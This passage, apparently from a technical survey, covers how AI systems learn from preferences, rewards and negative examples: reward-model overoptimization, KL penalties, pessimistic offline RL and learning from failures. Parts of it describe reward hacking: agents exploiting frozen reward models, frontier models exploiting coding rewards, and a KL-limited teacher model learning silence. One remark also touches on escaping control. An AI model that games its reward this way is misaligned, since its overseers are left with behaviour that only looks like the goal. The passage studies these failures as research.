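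Developers often have another AI model do the labeling because people are slow and expensive. This gives them as many labels as they want, but Kim and colleagues point out that if the labeler's preferences differ from people's, the model being trained converges to the labeler's preferences. More rounds of labeling reduce random error but not the labeler's systematic mistakes. A labeler trained on the original comparisons has no more evidence about C than those comparisons contain.

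The same limit applies to reward distillation, in which a model learns directly from the difference between two scores given by an existing reward model. These scores don't have the randomness of human answers, so the model can learn the reward model's scoring faster than it could from comparisons, but it learns nothing about people that isn't already in the reward model.

Repeating the process can even exaggerate the reward model's preferences. In one existing method, each round penalizes departures from the previous round's model instead of from the original reference. Kim and colleagues show that the changes then multiply. If each round doubles the odds of one response over another, ten rounds multiply them by 1,024, and eventually the model gives only the highest-scoring response. The researchers recommend keeping the original reference in every round, or subtracting from the scores what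 the model has already learned.

Even with perfect human labels, coverage improves only around the policy that training aims for. If a response starts out as likely as the best one but has a reward 1 point lower, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the ideal policy makes it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than the best one. A batch of 22,000 comparisons from the final model would contain it about twice at most. The later rounds are therefore very useful for training a model to act well, but nearly useless for measuring how bad a bad response is.

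## Can caution replace knowledge of what is bad?

A learner doesn't need to know how bad an act is if it never tries the act. Pessimism and KL penalties use this by making a learner avoid unfamiliar acts, even ones nobody has judged. The case for such caution starts with experiments in which learners weren't cautious enough in pursuing an inferred reward.

### Optimizing a learned reward too far

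*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior. A reward model learned from their answers, and the agent learned to maximize the model's score. These processes normally ran at the same time, so people kept seeing the agent's latest behavior. Most tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of human time.

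The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so a volley could go on forever. The early clips showed an agent that had barely begun to learn, so they probably gave the reward model many examples of lost points and few of points won.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations and tested nine games. Their agents beat an imitation baseline in seven games and exceeded human performance in two. Agents kept exploiting the reward model's mistakes only when the researchers froze the model and stopped collecting feedback. While feedback continued, people would see an exploit in the clips they judged, and their answers could correct the reward.

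Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this failure develops. They let a "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled comparisons, proxy reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimized policies against the proxies while tracking both scores. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

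$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, a policy whose divergence is about 7.4 times the best value has lost everything it gained.

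*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists preventing such exploitation first among the purposes of the KL penalty. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It can still keep a policy from going past the point where the gold score peaks. Stopping training early would do the same, but either method requires someone to know roughly where that peak is.

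The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, the risk shown in the earlier example of short, medium and long answers. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

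### How far the data allow a policy to go

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used recent models to study how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the gold standard. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons in total. Proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from these comparisons.

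Their theory treats optimization as choosing the best of several random draws. Suppose that rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ responses is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ better than average, and always choosing it takes a KL divergence of about $\log N$. A KL budget of $K$ therefore allows roughly the best of $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which only a share $p$ is relevant to a given prompt, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. Its average gain is therefore at most

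$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 13.3 if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 if one in a thousand is. A budget above that limit can't add real reward on average, but it leaves more room to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit by only about 2.3. If every response is relevant, it would take more than $10^{22}$ comparisons to double the largest gain possible with 300,000.

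The predicted growth matched the experiments closely, with $R^2$ between 97 and 99 percent, and fit better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. This is surprising because the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, whereas real reward models generalize from one response to another. The assumption of a bell curve is a more serious limitation because it leaves almost no room for rare disasters. The result is therefore a guide to average quality and can't show that a given budget is safe.

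Large deployed models also exploit their rewards. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from an international fund called the Alignment Project, describes reward exploitation in coding tasks as well documented in frontier models and cites three studies from 2025. Developers repair the reward whenever they find an exploit, but according to the agenda, this is likely to leave the exploits that are hardest to catch.

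### Good behavior from wrong rewards

The best evidence for caution comes from Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on standard datasets of simulated robots after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. One of the algorithms they used was ATAC, a pessimistic method for offline reinforcement learning. The table gives its scores under the true reward, on a scale where 100 is about expert level.

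| Robot and source of the data | Average in the data | Copying | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, all zeros | ATAC, random | ATAC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

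The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. In the first row, ATAC did better with every false reward than with the true one, even though the negated reward gives it points for the opposite of what its designers wanted.

This happens because an episode stops when the hopper falls, and a pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything the data don't show, including what would follow the end of an episode. Under any reward, it therefore prefers actions that keep it in recorded situations for a long time. For the hopper that means staying upright, and in this dataset the longest episodes also have the highest scores. Copying lacks this advantage because it also reproduces the actions that led to falls.

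Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner with a false reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to never reaching any } (s,a) \text{ with } \mu(s,a) = 0$$

The result is good only if the data have a "positive bias", meaning that for every false reward under consideration, any policy that solves this problem also does nearly as well as possible under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy meet this condition for any reward, since a learner that stays within such data has to act optimally. Data from mediocre policies can meet it too, if better episodes last longer. The proof also assumes single-policy coverage of the best policy.

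The courier's log shows why narrow data are an advantage here. Suppose the employer records every reward with the wrong sign, so that the lawn totals +1 and the tracks +10. A pessimistic learner still takes the path if its log contains only path deliveries. With the original log, which includes 500 lawn deliveries, the lawn's low end is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, higher than the path's −0.17, so the learner sends everyone across the lawn. If the log were split equally among the three routes, the learner would send everyone onto the train tracks.

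The other rows of the table are consistent with this. The hopper data from many policies contain several ways to stay upright, some much better than others, so the false rewards did more damage. Half-cheetah episodes never end early, so all the recordings have the same length. ATAC had nothing else to tell mediocre behavior from expert behavior when the two were mixed together, and it scored below the average of its training data.

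### The knowledge hidden in the data

Li and colleagues supplied some of the missing knowledge themselves. Before training on false rewards, they deleted records of hoppers and walkers falling, which would otherwise have made falling count as familiar. For each dataset and false reward, they also tested up to four strengths of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. Someone who lacks the true reward can't do that, so their results show what caution can achieve with the right setting, but not that a user could find that setting.

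Not every method described as pessimistic did well without the true reward. For the walker trained on mediocre data, the score of CQL, another popular cautious method, fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 when all rewards were replaced with zeros.

In a second group of experiments, robot arms had to reach goals, and successful episodes were shorter than failed ones. The researchers marked success as a state that continues forever, which made successes count as the longest episodes. They point out that without such marks, these data would generally have no positive bias. The robot recordings of Selvaraj and colleagues end at success but continue after a failure, so without these marks they could even favor failure.

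Deliberately deleting records of bad behavior can help. On Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with labeled safety violations, Li and colleagues removed every step with a violation and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC kept violations within the benchmark's limit on nine of 16 tasks, including one exactly at the limit. The best specialized method for each task, which also learned from the violations, stayed within the limit on seven. But on the four tasks that involve circling, ATAC's violations were about three to six times the limit. Someone still has to recognize bad behavior in a recording, but nobody has to estimate how bad it is.

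Li and colleagues see this as a way to avoid collecting harmful data. A model might learn not to produce hateful speech without seeing examples of it, and a medical system might learn not to harm patients without records of harmed patients. They also warn that the same mechanism preserves social biases in the data, which new reward labels can't easily correct. If the records contain only one way of treating a group of patients, a cautious learner will keep to it even when another would earn a higher reward.

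### Staying close to a model of people

A KL penalty measures a policy's distance from a model of people, which can be very different from its distance from the people themselves. Suppose an imitator learns from the courier's 10,000 deliveries, none of which crosses the tracks. These data don't rule out that the courier would sometimes cross, so if the imitator began by treating the three routes alike, it would give the tracks a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A policy that always crosses has a divergence from the imitator of $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Its divergence from the courier, who never crosses, is infinite. A budget of 10 nats per delivery would allow a collision every time, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats to the divergence from the imitator.

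In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, which only requires the imitator to give enough probability to what the person does. Safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{person})$, which can be infinite even if the policy and the person are both very close to the imitator.

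Cohen and colleagues prove that strange behavior need not eventually exhaust the budget, for an idealized imitator that considers every program that could explain a person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the path floods for the first time. For every program that describes the courier, there is a slightly longer one that acts the same until the first flood and then maximizes the reward by any means. The log contains no flood, so both programs fit it equally well. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator must keep giving it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

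A policy that maximizes reward after the flood therefore has a total divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits from the imitator, however long it runs. Here

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, $U$ is the reward, $E$ is the new event, and $c$ is a number that sets the policy's target. The amount of data doesn't appear in this bound. More data can only use up simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the supply of these runs out extraordinarily slowly. The policy is dangerous if the reward is imperfect and near-maximal reward requires something people would never accept.

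They tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. A copy of the model played a teacher talking to a student played by the original model. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier, and its total divergence from the original model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after those the original model would also have predicted silence. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat version's in 88.7 percent of comparisons.

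Ten nats correspond to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the trained model was further from people than from the imitator, as their argument predicts. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as frequent, because staying silent adds little divergence once the teacher has switched to silence. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

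A silent teacher is bad but not catastrophic. Silence was simple, but not because it maximized the reward, as the theory would require. The experiment supports the claim that an imitator allows simple behavior people would not show, and that optimization finds it. It doesn't show that current models would use such behavior to escape control. Still, neither budget was especially large compared with the summarization experiments by Song and colleagues, where the trained models had diverged from their references by 27 to 69.

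Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't necessarily help. A 1 percent budget on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others, would let a policy cross the tracks 1 percent of the time, even if the reference were the real courier. A finite KL budget around the real courier would rule out crossing altogether.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps all sufficiently plausible explanations $\nu$ of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

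$$\nu_{\text{cautious}}(a) = \min_{\nu\ \text{plausible}} \nu(a)$$

One plausible explanation of the courier's behavior is that he never crosses the tracks, so this imitator gives crossing them a probability of zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can cross them. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person it imitates. The imitator's action probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Requests become rarer over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation that they would trust where a catastrophe is possible.

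### When offline reinforcement learning beats copying

If the data are narrow and good, a cautious learner may end up doing little more than copying. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked when recorded rewards make a difference. They studied long tasks in which the total reward is at most 1, such as a single point for success. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the loss are

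$$\text{copying: } (C-1)H + \frac{SH}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N}$$

where $C$ is the coverage ratio of the best policy, $S$ the number of states, $H$ the horizon and $N$ the number of records. With pure expert data, copying is as good as any method can be in the worst case. When $C$ is above 1, more data shrinks only the second term for copying but both terms for offline reinforcement learning.

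This can matter even if the expert made no mistakes. If a robot starts from different positions than the expert did, the expert's data no longer match the states the best policy would visit, and $C$ rises. Rewards also help when only a few moments are critical. In a wide hall, a robot can move in almost any direction, but a narrow doorway requires one particular action. A robot that copies the expert has to reproduce the expert's choices in the hall too, while one that learns with rewards can choose any action that works.

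Kumar and colleagues compared copying with CQL on simulated robot arms. The expert data came from scripts, and the noisy data included failed attempts by a less reliable version of the same scripts. All the datasets for a task were the same size.

| Task | Copying, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
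| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

These success rates depended on careful tuning, which used only the recorded data. Without that tuning, CQL succeeded 22.8 percent of the time on the last task with expert data, less often than copying. On tasks where the data came from people controlling a robot hand, CQL and copying performed similarly. CQL scored 78.1 percent at hammering, compared with 71.0 percent for copying, and 79.1 percent at opening a door, compared with 86.3 percent for copying.

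The largest gains came from the noisy data, which showed the learner what happens after a mistake, how to recover, and which attempts earned no reward. Caution with expert data alone produced much smaller gains. Li and colleagues found that broader data made their agents worse when the rewards were wrong, but Kumar and colleagues saw a large improvement from broader data when the rewards were right. Whether narrow data are an advantage therefore depends on how far one can trust the reward.

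### When avoiding the unfamiliar is enough

Avoiding the unfamiliar works if the learner can always find a familiar action that leads to further familiar situations, and if those situations are acceptable. If the data also contain bad behavior, the reward must be accurate enough to distinguish it from acceptable behavior. The measure of familiarity must also exclude rare acts, which a penalty for deviating from an ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee. A warehouse robot that repeats a fixed set of movements in a fixed layout could meet these conditions. It would then never drive off the loading dock, so setting the reward for doing so to −10 or −1,000 would not change its behavior.

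A changed environment can leave no familiar option. After the flood, a pessimistic learner that has seen only path deliveries has no reason to prefer the lawn to the tracks. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a car that stops on a highway because the road markings look unfamiliar may cause a crash. Offline reinforcement learning handled milder changes well in experiments by Kumar and colleagues. When starting positions in a medium-sized maze were more varied, a simulated robot trained this way succeeded 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 55.2 percent for copying, but the data included those positions.

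A cautious learner can still surpass its demonstrators by combining good parts of different episodes, including failed ones. With the true reward, ATAC far outscored the many policies that produced the second hopper dataset. But the learner needs a reward that identifies the good parts, and negating the reward cut ATAC's score on that dataset by more than half. A cautious learner also can't discover an act that nobody recorded, such as crossing a railway that closed years ago. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and expect their proposal to allow performance somewhat above the human level but not the best possible.

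It is also hard to confirm from the log that a new policy is an improvement before trying it. One method, importance sampling, reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the recorded policy was. Like the coverage ratios for whole sequences, these weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a few episodes may determine the whole estimate. Jiang and Xie therefore consider the method suitable only for policies very close to the recorded one.

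Sometimes the right act is one that the data doesn't contain. A driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid a fallen scooter, and a doctor may need a treatment that appears nowhere in the hospital's records. A learner that treats all unrecorded acts as equally bad will choose the recorded act with the best value, even if every recorded act would lead to harm. Asking for help works if a person can answer in time. A system advising the doctor could probably wait for an answer, but a system driving the car could not. When a person does answer, they supply a judgment about the act that was missing from the data.

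## What do negative examples add?

A negative example is a record of behavior marked as unwanted or as worse than an alternative. For the courier's employer, it could be one report of someone crossing the tracks, with a note that nobody should do it again. We can learn from a labeled mistake without knowing how people err, which we would need to know to learn from an unlabeled one. The oldest results on what labels add come from research on how a learner could work out the rules of a language.

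### What good examples can't rule out

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a model of this problem that applies to any set of acceptable things, such as loads for a delivery bike. Suppose loads come in whole kilograms, and the employer's rule is either a weight limit, also in whole kilograms, or no limit. The learner sees acceptable loads one at a time, and every acceptable load turns up eventually. The learner guesses the rule after each load. It succeeds if, whatever the rule is, it makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

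No learner can always succeed. If there is no limit, a successful learner must at some point guess "no limit" after seeing only finitely many loads, the heaviest being, say, 30 kilograms. If every load after that is 30 kilograms or less, the right rule could be a limit of 30, so the learner must eventually switch to that guess. If heavier loads then appear, it must return to "no limit", and the cycle can repeat. A sequence built this way can include every load, which makes "no limit" correct, yet the learner never settles on it.

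Good examples never refute the hypothesis that everything is allowed. A single 35-kilogram load marked unacceptable refutes it, along with every limit of 35 kilograms or more. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a simple method for labeled examples that goes back to Gold. The learner lists the candidate rules and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong rule listed before the right one eventually conflicts with some example, so the learner reaches the right rule and stays there. This works for any list, even an infinite one, if every possible item eventually appears with a label.

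In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when acceptable examples alone are enough to learn a rule. Each rule needs a finite set of acceptable examples, called a tell-tale, that no stricter rule on the list allows in full. For a limit of 30 kilograms, a single 30-kilogram load is a tell-tale. "No limit" has none, because any finite set of loads also fits a limit equal to the heaviest load. If the employer rules out "no limit" in advance, the learner can guess that the limit is the heaviest load seen so far.

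Producing acceptable things is easier than finding the rule that defines them, but recognizing unacceptable things from good examples alone is as hard as finding the rule. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that for every countable list of candidate languages, some learner can eventually produce new sentences that all belong to the right one. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must decide whether a language model ever makes false statements. It proves that a detector trained only on true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could identify the rule from good examples, which is rarely possible. A detector also trained on labeled false statements can succeed for every countable list.

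These results assume unlimited data and put no bound on how long the learner takes. The positive result for detection also assumes that every possible statement eventually comes with a label. In practice, labels cover a small part of what a model might produce, so the result supports having negative examples but doesn't estimate how many are enough.

### When correct answers are enough

A learner that only has to act well may not need negative examples. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that is shown one correct answer to each of a set of questions and then has to answer new ones. A question can have millions of correct answers, such as differently worded proofs, and the learner only has to give one of them. It starts with a finite list of candidate rewards, each of which specifies which answers are correct.

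Suppose a strict candidate accepts only the answer 0, and a lenient one accepts both 0 and 1. If the strict one is true, every demonstration is a 0, so no demonstration can rule out the lenient one, like "no limit" in the bike example. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail here. It fits the demonstrations perfectly, but may follow the lenient candidate on new questions and answer 1.

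The safe choice is 0, which both candidates accept. Joshi and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for longer lists of candidates. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that accept each answer, gives the answer with the largest total, and then sees a correct answer. It drops every candidate that rejects the correct answer and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer, without being told whether that answer was wrong.

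The doubling keeps mistakes rare. It adds the weight of the candidates that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer. Dropping candidates removes at least as much weight, because the learner chose the answer with the most support. The total weight therefore never grows. The true reward always accepts the demonstration, so the learner never drops it, and its weight doubles with every mistake. If there are $|\mathcal R|$ candidates, then after $k$ mistakes

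$$2^k \le |\mathcal R|$$

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it gets. For questions drawn at random, Joshi and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate after $m$ demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal R| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

About 26,500 demonstrations are then enough for an error rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers.

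The method requires the true reward to be on its list of candidates. A direct implementation also stores a weight for every candidate, which is impossible for neural networks with many parameters. In addition, the method never learns whether 1 is acceptable. That doesn't matter as long as 0 is available, but if someone withdraws 0, or asks whether a colleague's answer of 1 was correct, the learner has no basis for a reply. One labeled example of the answer 1 would have settled the question.

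### Inferring a reward from failures

Several inverse reinforcement learning methods learn directly from labeled failures. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson introduced an early one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016). They point out that failures are easy to collect when a person learns by trial and error, and that failing on purpose can be easier than succeeding.

Their method uses a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $(w^+ + w^-)\cdot\phi$. The learner adjusts $w^+$ until its own behavior has the same average features as the successful demonstrations. It sets the other weights to

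$$w^- = \frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{fail}}}{\lambda}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ is the average of the features under the learner's current policy, $\mu_{\text{fail}}$ the average in the failures, and $\lambda$ a positive number chosen by the analyst. A feature that is more common in the failures than in the learner's behavior gets a negative weight. As the weights change, the policy changes too, and the learner repeats both steps.

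Suppose the courier's learner always takes the path and receives one failed delivery over the tracks. With time saved, mud and collisions as the features, the difference is (−1, 0, −1). The learner penalizes saving time as much as the collision, because the failed delivery included both. Successful deliveries that saved time would correct this by raising $w^+$ for that feature. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ the failure contributes −1 to the weight on collisions, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it contributes −10. The label is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which is closer to the true weight of −11.

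This method learned faster and generalized better than the version that uses only successes, both in simulations and on data from a real robot. The advantage was greatest when there were few successful demonstrations, as we would expect if failures fill gaps in the data that more successes could also fill.

Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a penalty by turning failures into inequalities. If crossing the tracks is worse than taking the path, then

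$$w_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{collision}} < 0$$

which excludes half of all the directions in which the weights could point. The true weights pass, and so do the wrong ones from the boardwalk example, under which saving time is bad. A second failure helps only if it involves a different combination of features.

Failures can also be used as behavior to avoid, without any attempt to explain them. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a classifier to measure how much an agent's behavior differs from recorded failures, and use that difference as a reward at every step. This method was competitive with existing ones on tasks where the ordinary reward comes only at the end. But behavior can differ from failures in many ways, so the agent still needs the ordinary reward to learn which ones succeed.

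Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) combine attraction and avoidance in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*. Their learner looks for a policy whose visit frequencies $d$ are close to those of good demonstrations, $d_G$, and far from those of bad ones, $d_B$:

$$\min_{d}\ \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_G) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_B)$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, so that the good data count for more, the problem is convex and the learner can reliably find the best solution. For a single choice, the solution makes each action's probability proportional to $(d_G/d_B^{\alpha})^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Suppose the good deliveries use the path 95 percent of the time and the lawn 5 percent, while the bad ones use each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner takes the lawn in only 0.3 percent of deliveries, compared with 5 percent if it copied the good data. Bad examples of crossing the tracks would change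 nothing here, because the good data contain no crossings and the first term already rules them out. For this kind of learner, negative examples mainly help separate good from bad behavior in data that mixes them.

### Ranked demonstrations

A ranked set of demonstrations contains negative examples even if nobody calls any of them a failure, since the lower-ranked ones show what to do less of. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from such rankings. T-REX draws pairs of demonstrations, cuts a shorter clip from each, and trains a neural network to give the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration a higher total reward. The training applies the Bradley–Terry model to these totals, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes the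 learned reward.

The contrast between poor and mediocre play can show what makes play better, and a learner can extrapolate from it to outperform the best demonstration. T-REX learned from 12 ranked demonstrations in each of eight Atari games. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs to compare, and far more pairs of clips. The demonstrations came from artificial agents at different stages of training, so they covered a wide range of skill. A log of competent drivers would contain much less variation.

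Following a trend beyond the data is also the main risk. If longer survival goes with higher scores in all the demonstrations, the learned reward may favor survival even where it stops helping, like the preference for longer answers in an earlier example. Ranking the demonstrations improves the reward along the dimensions in which they differ, but it can't show how bad a disaster is if none of them includes one. Poor play in Breakout, for example, includes nothing like a collision.

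### Prohibitions that explain what experts forgo

Good behavior can sometimes provide negative information if we already know part of the reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) assume that the analyst knows the expert's goal but not which states, actions or features are off limits. They also assume that the expert follows the noisy-choice model among the allowed courses of action.

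Forbidding something that the expert never did makes everything the expert did do more likely. If the known reward predicts a forbidden option with probability $p$, then ruling it out multiplies the likelihood of $n$ demonstrations by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

The algorithm repeatedly adds the prohibition that raises the likelihood most, and stops when the next one would raise it only a little. Scobee and Sastry tested it on simulated behavior and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

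Suppose the employer knows only that the courier likes to save time, so the lawn and the tracks each seem to be worth +1. With $\kappa = 1$, the model predicts that the courier crosses the tracks in 42 percent of deliveries. After 20 deliveries without a crossing, the log is about 58,000 times more likely if the tracks are prohibited than if they are not. A single delivery across the lawn rules out a prohibition on the lawn.

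If the employer already knows that the tracks are worth −10, the model predicts an average of only a third of a crossing in 10,000 deliveries, and the full log is just 1.4 times as likely with a prohibition as without one. An absence is informative only if we had a reason to expect the act. The inference therefore depends on the known part of the reward and on knowing that the courier could have crossed, since a fence would produce the same log.

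A prohibition also doesn't show how bad the forbidden act is. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) addresses this problem for robots that work near people, where nobody can define or simulate every way of injuring someone. It proposes using signs of carefulness, because people behave much more carefully when a catastrophe is possible. For example, suppose the courier loses 0.09 points by slowing down near the tracks, which lowers the chance of a collision from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the courier slows down anyway, they must consider a collision at least 0.09 / 0.009 = 10 points bad. That is more than the 10,000 deliveries could reveal. This estimate doesn't require any collisions, but it does require knowing what the courier believes about the risk.

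### Near misses and invented mistakes

In 1970 Patrick Winston wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from structures of toy blocks. He found it useful to show the program near misses, which fail to be an arch for a single reason. For example, if an arch stops being an arch when its two uprights are pushed together, then the gap between them matters. A heap of rubble is not an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program can learn very little from the label.

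The same holds for limits on behavior. Suppose the employer wants to know how close to the tracks a courier may walk, and all good deliveries kept at least 3 meters away. The minimum safe distance is then between 0 and 3 meters. Labeling a walk between the rails as unacceptable doesn't narrow that range, but labeling a walk at 2 meters as unacceptable narrows it to between 2 and 3 meters. If the learner assigns a 99.9 percent probability to a "bad" label, the label provides about 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit, about 90 times as much, if the probability is 50 percent.

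That calculation assumes the learner already has a feature for the danger. A learner trained on data without collisions may lack one, and more walks at 2 meters wouldn't show what happens when a train hits someone. One extreme failure can introduce a feature that the rest of the data lack. Estimating the feature's weight also requires either a record of how bad the failure was or comparisons with something almost as bad.

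Near misses are rare in logs, so researchers also make them up. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, start from the idea that a state close to a demonstration but never visited is probably worse, since otherwise the expert would have gone there. For a state $s$ outside the demonstrations, they aim for a value of

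$$V(s) = V(s') - \lambda\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

where $s'$ is the nearest demonstrated state and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The algorithm, VINS, creates such states by adding random noise to recorded ones. It also learns a model of what each action does. When the robot acts, it considers actions close to what copying would suggest and picks the one whose predicted next state has the highest value.

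A robot hand that has drifted 2 centimeters off course will then choose an action that brings it within 1 centimeter of the correct path over one that leaves it 4 centimeters away. On three simulated robot tasks, VINS did better than copying, without further interaction with the environment. Luo and colleagues prove that the policy stays close to the demonstrations if small errors can be corrected, which isn't the case when, for example, a robot falls off a cliff.

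This is a sensible way to act, but the invented values provide little information about what people want, because they measure distance instead of harm. The boardwalk next to the path would lose points for being off the path, although the courier would gain from taking it. A step off a station platform would lose as many points as a step of the same length in the other direction. Real failures are hard to collect, but they include actual consequences, while synthetic failures include only what the designer assumed.

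### Wrong answers in language model training

Real negative examples are easy to collect for mathematics problems, because a program can check a model's final answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split ordinary reinforcement learning into two parts, one that raises the probability of correct responses and one that lowers the probability of incorrect ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B with each part separately.

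Training only on incorrect responses improved on the original model whether the model had one attempt per problem or up to 256, and it often matched or beat standard methods that use both correct and incorrect responses. Training only on correct responses raised the success rate for a single attempt but lowered it for many attempts, because the model's responses became less varied.

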